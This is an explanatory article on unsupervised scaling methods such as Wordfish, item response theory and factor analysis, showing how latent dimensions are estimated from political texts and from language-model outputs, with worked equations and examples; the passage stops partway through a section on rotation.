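# Unsupervised recovery of latent dimensions from text and AI outputs: methods and limits

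## What it means to recover a dimension without labels

Unsupervised scaling is a family of statistical methods that place texts, or the people and systems that produced them, along a line that nobody labelled in advance. Psychologists built the earliest relatives of these methods to study test scores. Political scientists later adapted them to estimate parties' positions from the words in their manifestos and speeches. Researchers have begun to apply similar tools to AI systems, which produce more output than anyone could read.

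In a typical case, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the answers of ten large language models to the same 1,000 chat prompts to find what set one of them, xAI's Grok-4, apart from the other nine. They had no list of candidate differences, so they generated one with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as a few active features out of many. The two largest differences were that Grok-4 invited further interaction more often than the other models, by 46 percentage points, and clarified ambiguities more often, by 20. An analyst with a checklist of politeness, length and refusals would have missed the habit of clarifying ambiguities. For example, when a puzzle about eggs in a carton ended with a question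 about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out that the puzzle had no basket in it and went through several things the question might mean.

### From texts to positions

Most of these methods start from a document-feature matrix, a table with one row per text (or per model) and one column per counted feature, such as a word or a coded behaviour. In an invented example, four models each answer 1,000 prompts, and a researcher counts how many of each model's answers contain each of four features.

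| | Clarifying question | Offer to continue | Refusal | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 420 | 40 | 110 |
| Model B | 210 | 310 | 42 | 180 |
| Model C | 120 | 200 | 38 | 90 |
| Model D | 40 | 90 | 41 | 160 |

Clarifying questions and offers to continue both become less frequent from model A to model D. Refusals hardly vary, and the use of tables varies with little relation to the other columns. A latent dimension is an unobserved quantity that a researcher infers from the way many observed features vary together, and here a single one would account for nearly all the variation in the two left-hand columns. A model's position, usually written θ (theta), is its estimated place on that dimension. The counts alone give the order A, B, C, D, but they don't determine what it means. A's answers might be more sociable than D's, less certain, or simply longer, with more room for both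 features.

Scaling gives every row a place on a continuous line. *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Scaling of Political Texts* (Glavaš, Nanni and Ponzetto, 2017) describes the aim of political scaling as ordering parties and politicians by their positions on some political dimension, such as left to right. Classification sorts rows into groups that the researcher defined beforehand. Clustering also produces groups, but derives them from the data. Clustering the four models above might well put A with B and C with D, which would hide the fact that B is almost as close to C as to A.

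Classification is normally a form of supervised learning, in which the researcher supplies labelled examples and an algorithm learns a rule that reproduces the labels. What the classifier learns depends on which two groups the researcher chooses to contrast, such as speeches by government and opposition members, or flattering and frank answers from a chatbot. The researcher therefore has a fair idea of what the output is supposed to mean, but the output doesn't represent differences that nobody thought to label. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm has only the features to work with.

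The Grok-4 comparison falls somewhere between the two. Jiang and colleagues knew which model had written each answer, but they were not given the features. For each feature, they took the share of Grok-4's answers that contained it and subtracted the highest share among the other nine models. This addresses the same need as scaling, although it is not strictly scaling because no model receives a position.

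### The choices that remain

A researcher who supplies no labels still decides which texts to analyse, which features to count, how many dimensions to fit and what to call them. Any of these decisions can change the result.

The choice of texts affects which dimension a method recovers. Much of the evidence concerns Wordfish, a model that infers positions from word counts and that Slapin and Proksch introduced in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts* (2008). *How to Avoid Pitfalls in Statistical Analysis of Political Texts* reports an application of Wordfish to German manifestos from 1969 to 2005. The model recovered left-right positions from various subsets of the words, but when it was run on the entire manifestos for the whole period, its estimates largely followed what parties were talking about at the time rather than where they stood on it. Glavaš and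 colleagues met a related problem in speeches from the European Parliament. They joined each party's speeches into one text and kept the 25 parties with more than 15,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Parties from the same country then looked alike partly because their members mentioned the same national issues, whatever their ideology. The proposed remedy was to extract the relevant passages before scaling, which requires somebody to decide what is relevant. When the texts are AI outputs, the choice of prompts matters in the same way. A set of well-specified coding tasks, for example, might give a model far fewer occasions to ask for clarification than a set of ambiguous riddles would.

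Choosing which features of the text to count is a more technical difficulty. Before counting words, analysts commonly drop "stop words" such as *the* and *of*, cut words down to their stems, and remove very rare or very common terms. *The Nuts and Bolts of Party Congress Research* notes that computer scientists and linguists regard these steps as uncontroversial. Denny and Spirling (2018), in *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, found that these steps have "profound effects" on unsupervised results, and argued that substantive theory is typically too vague to guide the selection of features. Advice from supervised work does not necessarily carry over. A plausible reason is that supervised analysts can try several versions and keep the one that best predicts the labels, which unsupervised analysts don't have. Some steps are less risky than others. Nanni, Glavaš and colleagues (2019),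 in *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics*, reduced words to their dictionary forms (*voted* to *vote*) and obtained about the same agreement with expert placements as before. Stemming is cruder and can turn *party* into *part*.

Methods that compare texts by word counts can misjudge how similar their meanings are, even after the text is cleaned. Two speakers can condemn homophobia in sentences that share almost no words, and such a method will place them far apart. It will place a sentence saying that migrants increase crime close to one saying that they reduce it, because the two share most of their vocabulary. Nanni and colleagues give both examples as reasons to replace words with representations of their meaning.

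Learned features avoid some of this, but they also depend on choices. Jiang and colleagues passed every answer through one "reader" model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which SAE features became active. The company Goodfire had trained the SAE on a large collection of chatbot conversations. It has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 have descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, anyone who uses this tool to search for harmful behaviour will be missing some of the relevant features.

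Standard Wordfish always fits exactly one dimension, whether the texts vary in one way or in five. *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content* presents an extension with two latent dimensions, in which some policy categories contribute to both.

Naming the dimension is the last step and the one critics have challenged most. According to Nanni and colleagues, a frequent complaint about unsupervised scaling is that it gives no way to tell which policy dimension, if any, the positions capture. One response is to bring in outside knowledge at the start. König, Marbach and Osnabrügge (2013), in *Estimating Party Positions across Countries and Time*, estimated left-right positions for 388 parties in 25 countries, using expert survey data as prior information so that they would not have to interpret the dimension afterward. This gives the dimension an intended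 meaning, but the estimates then depend partly on human judgments of where parties stand. With an SAE, another language model writes the names. Jiang and colleagues showed that model ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that do not, and asked it for a label. The labels can be indirect. When the known difference between two sets of answers was an "organized" tone, a leading feature was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content", which could easily have misled a reader who did not already know the difference.

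### Three senses of "unanticipated"

Researchers may mean different things when they call a dimension unanticipated. They often present evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

In the most modest claim, the researcher picks the features but does not specify how they will vary together, so only the direction is learned from the data. *Scaling hand-coded political texts* starts from the Manifesto Project, a long-running research effort whose human coders had already sorted the content of party manifestos into policy categories. It applies a relative of Wordfish to the category counts to learn which policies go with left and which with right, while assuming as little as possible about the answer. Such an analysis can show that two categories belong together when nobody thought so, but it cannot find an issue for which the project had no category. AI benchmarks and questionnaires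 have the same limitation, since somebody wrote every item.

A stronger claim is that the features were learned too, as they were in the Grok-4 comparison, where no one specified "clarifies ambiguities" as a feature to count. This allows a much larger range of findings, although the reader model and the conversations behind the SAE still limit it. Word counts are an intermediate case because the vocabulary comes from the texts, but the researcher decides to count words and ignore, for instance, the order of an argument.

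Both claims can be true without anyone having been surprised. In the most demanding sense, a result is "unanticipated" only if it contradicted what the investigators expected and also held on fresh data. No algorithm can guarantee this, because it depends on how the research went. Jiang and colleagues describe their Grok-4 finding as surprising, and they had a language model check every answer for each proposed property. But these were the same answers that had suggested the properties, so the check can show whether the description fits them, not whether Grok-4 would show the same habits with new prompts.

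Studies of recorded votes in the European Parliament had led scholars to expect a left-right pattern in its speeches. Proksch and Slapin (2010), in *Position Taking in European Parliament Speeches*, applied Wordfish to the speeches and reported with surprise that they did not find the expected evidence. The estimated positions fitted party attitudes to European integration better. Glavaš and colleagues later compiled their own set of speeches and saw the same tendency on two of their three measures of agreement with expert placements. This gives the finding some support, but their speeches came from the same parliamentary term, so their study is closer to a second analysis of one period than to a test on new data.

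### A short history

The basic idea dates to 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general factor explained the correlations. His work began factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many features with a few latent dimensions. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone extended the approach to several factors.

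Test theory approached the problem by modeling answers to individual questions. During the 1950s and 1960s, Frederic Lord in the United States, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and the Austrian-born sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld independently developed what became item response theory (IRT). It explains each answer by the respondent's position and by properties of the question, chiefly its difficulty and, in many versions, its discrimination, which is how strongly it separates respondents at different positions. IRT was not widely used until computing became cheap in the late 1970s and 1980s.

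Voting records in a legislature are much like test results. A member of parliament votes yes or no on hundreds of bills, as a pupil answers hundreds of questions, except that no vote is the correct answer. In the 1980s the American political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal used this similarity to place members of the US Congress on a line based on their recorded votes, without first coding any bill as liberal or conservative.

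Glavaš and colleagues trace the goal of estimating ideological beliefs by computer to 1965, but date the first text-based methods to around 2000, when Michael Laver and John Garry scored documents with a dictionary of words to which they had assigned positions. In 2003 Laver, Garry and Kenneth Benoit introduced Wordscores, a supervised scaling method that replaced the dictionary with reference texts of known position. In 2008 Slapin and Proksch introduced Wordfish, which needs no reference texts. They demonstrated it on German parties from 1990 to 2005, and it became the standard unsupervised method in the field. More recent scaling algorithms, including those of Glavaš and colleagues and Nanni and colleagues, compare texts using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words of similar meaning.

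Applying these methods to AI systems required little new mathematics. Researchers treat language models as the pupils and benchmark questions as the exam, then apply factor analysis or item response theory as before. Work on free text is newer, and the main change there has been in the features, from words to those learned by a sparse autoencoder.

### Kinds of evidence

Studies of these methods use several kinds of evidence, which support claims of different strength. Planted structure, a difference that the experimenter puts into the data, allows the cleanest scoring. Jiang and colleagues, for example, had one model answer the same questions in different tones and checked whether their method recovered the tone. Success shows that a method can find differences of that size and type, but real differences between systems may be fainter, or of a type that no experimenter would think to plant.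 Agreement with an outside measure, such as a survey in which experts place parties from left to right, helps establish what a dimension means, but only where such a measure exists. Comparison with a supervised classifier shows how much accuracy is lost without labels. Factor analyses of AI test scores, questionnaires and recorded behaviour can show how many dimensions a given table needs, but the answer depends on which models and items are in the table. A dimension that nobody expected has no known answer to check against, so the case for it has to rest on whether it recurs in new data and whether it predicts behaviour that was not used to estimate it.

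## How Wordfish and item response theory estimate positions

Wordfish and item response theory come from different fields but work in much the same way. Both start from a table, assume that each row has a position that affects the values in its cells, and express that assumption as an equation. They then find the positions that make the observed table most probable. The two methods differ mainly in where the table comes from.

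### The Wordfish equation

Wordfish treats the number of times word j appears in text i as a Poisson variable. The Poisson distribution is the standard model for counts of independent events, such as calls arriving at a switchboard. Its only parameter is the rate λ (lambda), which is the expected count. Wordfish gives every combination of text and word its own rate:

log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

The term αᵢ (alpha) accounts for the length of the text, since a manifesto twice as long will contain about twice as many of most words. ψⱼ (psi) accounts for how common the word is overall. θᵢ is the text's position, and βⱼ (beta) is the word's discrimination. The sign of β shows at which end of the line the word is used more, and its size shows how strongly the word's rate changes with position. Because the equation gives the logarithm of the rate, an increase of one unit in θ multiplies the expected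 count of a word with β = 1 by about 2.72 and divides that of a word with β = −1 by the same number.

Suppose that two texts have the same length (α = 0) and lie at θ = −1 and θ = +1. The words "welfare" and "military" are equally common overall (ψ = 1 for both), but β is −1 for "welfare" and +1 for "military". The expected counts are then:

| | "welfare" | "military" |
|---|---|---|
| Text at θ = −1 | 7.39 | 1 |
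| Text at θ = +1 | 1 | 7.39 |

For "welfare" in the text at θ = −1, the log rate is 0 + 1 + (−1)(−1) = 2, and e² is 7.39.

A single count reveals little about position. If the text at θ = −1 were three times as long, it would contain "military" three times instead of once, although its position would be the same. The ratio of "welfare" to "military" would still be 7.39 to 1. Dividing this ratio by the corresponding one for the other text gives an odds ratio of (7.39 × 7.39)/(1 × 1), or 54.6, whose logarithm is 4. In terms of the equation, the α and ψ terms cancel and only the product of two differences remains:

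log odds ratio = (β₁ − β₂)(θ₁ − θ₂) = (−1 − 1)(−1 − 1) = 4

All the information about position is in ratios of this kind. In *Everything you always wanted to know about text scaling*, a talk on what these methods have in common, Lowe (2012) called this "relative proportional emphasis", meaning that writers take a position by using some words more often relative to others. With only two words, Lowe noted, an analyst can skip the model and take the logarithm of the ratio of their counts, after adding a small constant to each count to handle zeros. *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts* proposes basing left-right scales on log odds ratios instead of the usual relative frequencies.

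*Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content* derives the product βθ from a spatial model. It gives each word or policy category a location c on the same line as the texts, and assumes that the word's log frequency in a text falls in proportion to the squared distance between them, (θ − c)². The square expands to θ² − 2θc + c². α absorbs the θ² term because it depends only on the text, and ψ absorbs the c² term because it depends only on the word. This leaves the text's position θ multiplied by a number specific to the word, β.

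### Finding the estimates

An analyst starts with only the counts and has to estimate all four sets of parameters. The usual procedure, which Riesch (2025) sets out step by step in *Wordkrill*, relies on the fact that each half of the problem is easy once the other is solved. Given ψ and β for every word, the analyst can estimate α and θ for a text with an ordinary Poisson regression, which is a regression for counts. The same method gives ψ and β for a word when α and θ are known for every text.

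For a text with seven mentions of "welfare" and one of "military", the word parameters from the example above give log 7 = α + 1 − θ and log 1 = α + 1 + θ, so θ = −0.97 and α = −0.03. A real text has thousands of words and no pair of values fits them all, so the regression finds the pair that makes the observed counts most probable. With that pair, the expected word counts have the same sum as the actual counts, and the sums also match when each count is multiplied by its word's β.

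The full procedure is as follows.

1. Choose starting values. ψ starts at the logarithm of the word's mean count, and α at the logarithm of the text's mean count relative to that of the first text. Subtracting both from the logged counts leaves the variation that length and commonness do not explain. A singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a table into products of a row pattern and a column pattern, then supplies starting values for θ and β.
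2. Hold ψ and β fixed and estimate α and θ for each text.
3. Rescale θ so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1.
4. Hold α and θ fixed and estimate ψ and β for each word.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates barely change.

Step 3 is necessary because doubling every θ and halving every β would leave their products, and therefore the fit, unchanged. The counts also don't determine which end of the line is which, so the analyst picks two texts and specifies which has the lower θ. This choice can flip the line but doesn't affect the distances along it.

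Lowe's talk identified a less obvious gap, which is that adding the same number to every β does not change the fit if α changes to compensate. In the two-word example, β values of 0 and 2 would produce the same four counts as −1 and +1 if α were 1 for the text at θ = −1 and −1 for the other. In *Package 'austin'*, the manual for an R implementation of Wordfish, Lowe handles this with a prior that mildly favours β values close to zero. An analyst should therefore compare words with one another and not attach much meaning to whether a particular β is just above or below zero.

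Choosing a pair of texts to set the direction doesn't guarantee that the line measures what the analyst intended. Huang (2017), in *Use Wordfish for Ideological Scaling*, collected posts about the 2016 US presidential election by 42 users of an online debate forum. Twenty-two described themselves as very conservative, and the others as very liberal, socialist or communist. Huang picked one user from each camp at random and required the left-wing one to have the lower score. The scores did not separate the two camps, and the left-wing users' scores were if anything higher. Huang tentatively suggested that the camps had similar views of the candidates. It seems at least as likely that the main difference in these users' vocabulary had little to do with the candidates, and Huang suggested keeping only the ideological parts of the discussion next time.

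Standard errors for θ usually come from the shape of the likelihood around its peak. The more sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from the estimate, the smaller the standard error. Slapin and Proksch also proposed a parametric bootstrap, in which the analyst draws about 500 new tables of counts from Poisson distributions with the fitted rates, refits the model to each and records how far the positions move. Both methods assume that the model is correct, and the bootstrap's simulated tables satisfy its assumptions even if the real texts do not.

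### Reading a fitted model

quanteda's *Wordfish*, a tutorial for an R package for text analysis, fits the model to 14 speeches from the Irish parliament's debate on the 2010 budget. The only hint about position was that Enda Kenny, the leader of the opposition party Fine Gael, should have a lower θ than Brian Cowen, the prime minister.

The resulting scores separate government from opposition perfectly. Brian Lenihan, the finance minister, and Cowen have almost the same score, at 1.79 and 1.78. Ministers from the Green Party, the junior coalition partner, range from 0.15 to 1.18, and every opposition speaker is below zero, with Labour's Joan Burton lowest at −1.14. The standard errors run from 0.016 for Burton to 0.07 for two of the Greens, so the scores clearly separate Burton from Lenihan and Cowen but don't distinguish the two men from each other.

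To interpret the line, analysts sort the words by β and read the two ends of the list. In the Irish speeches, β is 0.69 for *our*, 0.19 for *the* and −0.83 for *said*. Lenihan and Burton are 2.93 units apart, and the β values of *our* and *the* differ by 0.50. The product of these differences is the log odds ratio, so under the model *our* should be about 4.3 times as frequent relative to *the* in Lenihan's speech as in Burton's. Perhaps ministers spoke of "our" economy while their opponents dwelt on what ministers had "said", but the β values alone can't confirm that.

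The extremes of such a list can mislead, because a word that one speaker used once or twice can easily end up with a large β. *Distress* and *notwithstanding* both have a β of 1.80, much higher than *our*, but they are the rarest words that the tutorial lists, with a ψ of −4.46. Their identical estimates suggest that they have identical counts in all 14 speeches. Analysts therefore often plot β against ψ and give more weight to words that discriminate well and are also reasonably common.

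According to Riesch, an earlier application of Wordfish to these speeches assumed that the speakers differed mainly over fiscal austerity and social protection. The estimated positions only partly fit that assumption. Sinn Féin campaigned against austerity, and Riesch describes it as an anti-system party, but its scores of −0.08 and −0.04 are much closer to the government's than Labour's are. A dimension based on differences in style between ministers and their critics would separate government from opposition equally well.

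### Item response theory

Item response theory was designed for people answering questions. In its two-parameter form, the probability that respondent i answers "yes" (or correctly) to item j is

P(yes) = logistic(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The difficulty bⱼ is the position at which a respondent has a 50 per cent chance of saying yes. The discrimination aⱼ determines how quickly that chance changes around this point. If b = 0, a respondent at θ = 1 has a 62 per cent chance of saying yes when a is 0.5, and an 88 per cent chance when a is 2.

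The Rasch model is the special case in which every item has the same discrimination, so the number of yes answers contains all the information about a respondent's position. The two-parameter model lets discrimination (a) vary between items, so it also matters which items got a yes. Suppose two pupils each get one of two questions right, one pupil the question with a = 2 and the other the question with a = 0.5. The Rasch model gives them the same position, while the two-parameter model places the first pupil higher. The two-parameter model needs more data because it has to estimate each item's discrimination from the answers, but those estimates are much of what a researcher hoping to discover a dimension is looking for.

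Estimation follows the same principle as in Wordfish. The estimate of θ is the value that makes a respondent's whole string of answers most probable. Software can alternate between estimating respondents' positions and item parameters. A more common approach assumes that respondents' positions come from a normal distribution, estimates the item parameters by averaging over that distribution, and then estimates each respondent's position. The assumption also makes a finite estimate possible for a pupil who gets everything right. Without it, no finite estimate exists, because a higher θ always fits that pupil's answers better.

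The multidimensional form replaces the single position with several:

P(yes) = logistic(a₁ⱼθ₁ᵢ + a₂ⱼθ₂ᵢ + … + dⱼ)

Here dⱼ replaces the difficulty parameter, and each item has a separate discrimination for each dimension. For example, a word problem in a mathematics exam might depend on both reading and arithmetic. Because the model adds the terms, a pupil who is strong in one can make up for being weak in the other.

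### Words as items, texts as respondents

Multiplying out the two-parameter model gives log odds of −aⱼbⱼ + aⱼθᵢ, which is a constant for the item plus its discrimination times the respondent's position. The Wordfish terms ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ have the same structure, with words in place of items and texts in place of respondents. Wordfish also needs the term αᵢ because texts vary in length, whereas respondents normally answer the same set of items.

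*Scaling hand-coded political texts* relates Wordfish to the nominal response model, which R. Darrell Bock introduced in 1972 for multiple-choice questions whose options have no natural order. An exam has several questions with different options, whereas a text is more like one question asked thousands of times, with the vocabulary as the options. If an analyst fixes the total number of words in a text, α drops out and the Poisson model becomes a model of each word's share. With only "welfare" and "military" as options, the share of "military" in the earlier example is logistic(2θ), which is a two-parameter item with a = 2 and b = 0. At θ = 1, the share is 88 per cent, or 7.39 out of 8.39.

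With more than two words, a word with a middling β has its largest share somewhere in the middle of the line, because words with higher or lower β take larger shares toward the ends. The chance of a yes to a yes-or-no item, by contrast, always rises or always falls along the line. A Rasch version of Wordfish, with the same β for every word, wouldn't be useful, because a text's position would raise or lower all of its counts together, and this effect couldn't be distinguished from that of the text's length.

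The important difference is that IRT needs coded answers, so someone must decide before the analysis what the items are and what counts as "yes" or "correct". In Wordfish, any word that appears in the texts can be a column. As Lowe said in the talk, a table of word frequencies is not a set of survey responses. A legislator who votes against a welfare bill has rejected it, but one whose speech never contains the word "welfare" may have been speaking about another subject, such as fisheries. In *Practical issues in text scaling models*, Lowe and Benoit (2011) list assumptions about how political words are generated among the problems that distinguish text scaling from voting models and IRT.

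Coding also makes the data easier to interpret, because a researcher who records whether a chatbot refused each of 500 requests knows what every cell in the table means, and synonyms and word order don't affect the values. IRT applied to such data might show that refusals of medical and legal requests measure different things.

### The common form of scaling models

Older methods such as factor analysis, principal component analysis (PCA) and correspondence analysis also describe each cell of a table using the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Their one-dimensional versions compare as follows.

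| Method | Usual content of a cell | Description of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Wordfish | Word count | log expected count = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ |
| Two-parameter IRT | Yes or no | log odds of yes = −aⱼbⱼ + aⱼθᵢ |
| Factor analysis | Measurement, such as a test score | value = meanⱼ + loadingⱼ × θᵢ + error |
| PCA | Measurement | value ≈ meanⱼ + weightⱼ × θᵢ |
| Correspondence analysis | Count | share of all counts ≈ rᵢcⱼ(1 + uᵢσvⱼ) |

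Factor analysis and PCA look nearly identical here but have different aims. Factor analysis gives each column its own error variance, so the factor only has to explain what the columns share. PCA has no separate error variances and finds the positions and weights that minimize total squared error. Neither method has a term for text length. In PCA on raw word counts, the first component often reflects little more than length, because long texts tend to have higher counts for every word. Converting the counts to shares first removes most of this problem.

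Lowe's talk placed scaling models for word counts between two extremes. In the simplest model, all texts use words in the same proportions, so expected counts depend only on each text's length and each word's overall frequency. In the most complex, every cell in the table of counts has an extra parameter, so the model reproduces the table without summarising it. Scaling models replace these extra parameters with the best approximation that multiplies one number per text by one number per word, which the leading part of an SVD provides. The statistician Leo Goodman's row-column model uses this approximation in a model of log counts. Wordfish is the same model with the parameters grouped differently and different constraints.

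Correspondence analysis produces nearly the same estimates without a probability model. It uses each text's share of all the words (r) and each word's share (c) to calculate the table expected if texts and words were unrelated, then applies an SVD to the scaled differences between the actual and expected tables. The vectors u and v correspond to θ and β, and σ measures the strength of the association. When σ is small, the results closely approximate those of Wordfish. In the two-word example, where the association is very strong, correspondence analysis gives a σ of 0.76 and the log model gives 1. With β values of ±0.1 instead of ±1, both would give 0.10 to two decimal places.

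Even Wordscores, the supervised method that uses reference texts, belongs to this family. One way to do correspondence analysis is to give each word the average score of the texts in which it occurs, then give each text the average score of its words, and repeat both steps, with some rescaling, until the scores settle. Wordscores fixes the scores of the reference texts and makes a single pass. Lowe applied the repeated procedure to the small artificial example from the original Wordscores article, in which the unknown text should score −0.45. A single pass gave −0.448, and eight more iterations gave −0.450.

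Lowe concluded that "there's only one way to do it", and the algebra largely supports this for word counts. When two of these methods give different results for the same table, the cause is more likely to be how they handle document length, rare words or noise than how they define a dimension. Repeating the analysis with another of these methods is therefore a weak check on a surprising result.

### When the assumptions fail

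Wordfish assumes that, given a text's position and length, each word occurs independently of the others. In practice, phrases repeat, and a paragraph about hospitals will contain "nurses" and "patients" together. If every word belonged to a fixed two-word phrase, the model would treat each phrase as two pieces of evidence, and its standard errors would be about 30 per cent too small. The standard errors in the Irish example are probably too small for this reason. One alternative Lowe lists is the block bootstrap, which resamples whole stretches of text and so keeps neighbouring words together. It can't restore the word order, which is lost when the text is reduced to counts. Riesch accepts that loss, arguing that sentences whose meaning depends crucially on order are rare and that counts usually give a fair approximation over a whole document.

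Wordfish also assumes that a word means the same thing wherever it occurs. Riesch gives the example of *chip*, which may be a snack or a piece of electronics. Each word has only one β, so a word that the left favours in one debate and the right in another may end up with a β near zero, and the evidence from both debates is lost. Synonyms cause the opposite problem, because Wordfish estimates separate parameters for *debts* and *liabilities*, using fewer occurrences for each.

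Analysts usually respond by narrowing the texts to one period or subject. Lauderdale and Herzog (2014) developed a method, Wordshoal, that can keep many subjects. It runs Wordfish separately on each legislative debate and then combines the results with a factor model, so words need a stable meaning only within a debate. Enough legislators must speak in several debates to connect the debates to one another. This design would suit AI systems rather well, since a researcher can have every model answer every prompt.

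The Poisson distribution implies that the variance of a count equals its mean. Real counts often vary more. A party may mention farming in every manifesto but devote pages to it after a bad harvest, and the model will take the jump as strong evidence of a changed position. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with one more parameter, φ (phi):

variance = μ(1 + μ/φⱼ)

where μ is the expected count. For an expected count of 7.39, the Poisson standard deviation is 2.7. With φ = 2 it becomes 5.9, so that a count of 20 is about two standard deviations above expectation instead of nearly five. As φ grows, the extra variance disappears and the model turns back into Wordfish.

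*Scaling hand-coded political texts* uses this variant with a separate φ for each policy category, partly because human coders interpret the categories differently and partly because some issues dominate particular campaigns. Several categories had a variance at least five times their mean, and the excess was largest for categories missing from many manifestos. A simpler correction is a quasi-Poisson model, in which the variance is a multiple of the mean. Quanteda's *textmodel_wordfish* offers this model, and the analyst can estimate one multiple for the whole table or one per feature. Slapin and Proksch reported that their estimates for German parties were insensitive to distributional assumptions, so in long, carefully written texts the choice may affect the error bars more than the order of the parties. Estimates from short texts with a few bursts of repetition are less likely to be so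 robust.

The assumption of a single dimension is the hardest to defend. If parties disagree about both taxes and immigration, their estimated positions will reflect whichever disagreement affects their vocabulary more, or some mixture of the two. Riesch cites earlier work showing that fitting too few dimensions biases the estimates and can distort the meaning of the dimension. Even if there is only one main dimension, it may reflect differences in topic, style or dialect. Scaling each subject separately avoids some of these problems, but someone must first sort the passages by subject.

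### Wordkrill and the multidimensional case

Riesch's own answer, Wordkrill, adds more products to the Wordfish equation:

log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + β₁ⱼθ₁ᵢ + β₂ⱼθ₂ᵢ + …

Wordkrill gives each text a position and each word a weight on every dimension. The analyst chooses how many dimensions to fit. Like Wordfish, Wordkrill takes its starting values from an SVD, but it uses one pair of row and column patterns per dimension. Riesch warns that careless starting values can bias the result.

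Positions on each dimension should have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and should be uncorrelated with positions on the others, although rotating the axes would still leave the fit unchanged. Riesch recommends estimating everything jointly, rather than alternating between texts and words, and accepting any solution that meets these conditions within a tolerance. For normally distributed positions at the 95 per cent level, Riesch's formula gives a tolerance of about 0.11 for 797 texts but about 1.6 for 14, which is larger than the target variance. Supposedly separate dimensions could therefore be substantially correlated in a small collection. Large collections have a different problem, because real disagreements are often correlated. If parties that favour low taxes also tend to favour strict immigration rules, a method that requires uncorrelated positions has to separate the two issues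 artificially. Riesch acknowledges that this can distort the space.

The two-dimensional model in *Scaling hand-coded political texts* keeps its axes distinct by letting the researcher choose which policy categories may contribute to both. This makes the axes easier to name, but the researcher has to know roughly what they should contain beforehand.

With two dimensions, Wordkrill divided the Irish budget speeches into three main groups: Fianna Fáil, the party of Lenihan and Cowen; the Greens and some Labour speakers; and most of Fine Gael with Sinn Féin and the rest of Labour. In the one-dimensional fit, the Greens had been nearest to Fianna Fáil. Adding a third dimension separated Sinn Féin from Labour. Riesch interprets the main dimension as economic pragmatism against social concern, but the words support this only loosely, since *social* and *welfare* are at the opposite end from *society*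 and *sick*. The other dimension seems clearer, with *party* and *Fianna* at the partisan end and *investment* and *efficiency* at the managerial end. Fourteen speeches are very few for estimating two or three positions per speech and weights for every word.

Riesch also tried Wordkrill on 797 speeches about migration in the German Bundestag between 2015 and 2019. It found neither of the patterns one would expect, which were separate party clusters and a shift among the established parties after the far-right AfD entered parliament in 2017. Members of all parties were scattered across the whole space, and the dimensions could not be sensibly interpreted from their words. One had *hospitality* at one end and *helpful* at the other. Fitting only one dimension left the positions just as chaotic, and adding a third mostly picked up changes over time. Riesch attributes the failure to some speeches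 being short, with as few as 68 counted words, and to individual debates dealing with different pieces of legislation.

Chatbot answers to assorted prompts are more like these speeches than like party manifestos. Because the answers are short, a researcher can join all of a model's answers into one text, and can keep the mix of subjects equal by giving every model the same prompts. Even after both steps, the largest remaining difference in vocabulary may still not be a difference in behaviour.

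## What the mathematics leaves undetermined

More text makes estimates more precise, but it can't distinguish between two sets of estimates that predict exactly the same data. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the observed data. Wordfish, item response theory models and factor analysis are not identifiable until the analyst adds conventions that pick one of many equivalent solutions. Some of these conventions are harmless, but others determine which dimensions the researcher names.

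### Direction and scale

Position enters the Wordfish equation only through the product βθ. Since (−β)(−θ) = βθ, reversing the sign of every β and every θ leaves the expected counts and the likelihood unchanged. In the Irish budget debate, ministers could equally have had negative scores and the opposition positive ones. Two-parameter IRT has the same symmetry if the difficulties also change sign. With several dimensions, each can flip separately, so a ten-dimensional model has 1,024 equivalent versions from sign changes alone.

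Any rule that fixes the sign will do. Wordfish users specify the order of two texts. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, gave each factor the sign that made its skew positive. The choice matters mainly when someone combines several fits. If half the bootstrap runs come out reversed, a text's average position will be close to zero, even if it is far from the centre in each run.

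Researchers usually fix the scale of θ by setting its variance to 1, as in Wordfish. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention in estimating the abilities of more than 80 language models from their answers to mathematics problems. With the mean at zero, a θ of 2 means two standard deviations above the average of the texts or models in that table. Adding a few extreme rows to the table would move that value closer to zero, and positions from separate fits aren't comparable unless the tables share texts or items that link them.

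### Rotation

With two or more dimensions, the analyst can also rotate the axes. Suppose a factor analysis of two features gives the loadings (the weights that relate features to factors) in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows the same loadings after a 45-degree rotation.

| | Original loadings | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 0.6) | (−0.42, 0.42) |

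If the factors are uncorrelated, the model's predicted correlation between two features is the inner product of their loadings. For the original axes this is 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0, and after the turn it is 0.57 × (−0.42) + 0.57 × 0.42, which is also 0. The share of each feature's variance that the factors explain is the inner product of its loadings with themselves, and it stays at 0.64 for feature 1 and 0.36 for feature 2. The respondents' positions turn along with the loadings, so the predictions for each respondent don't change either.

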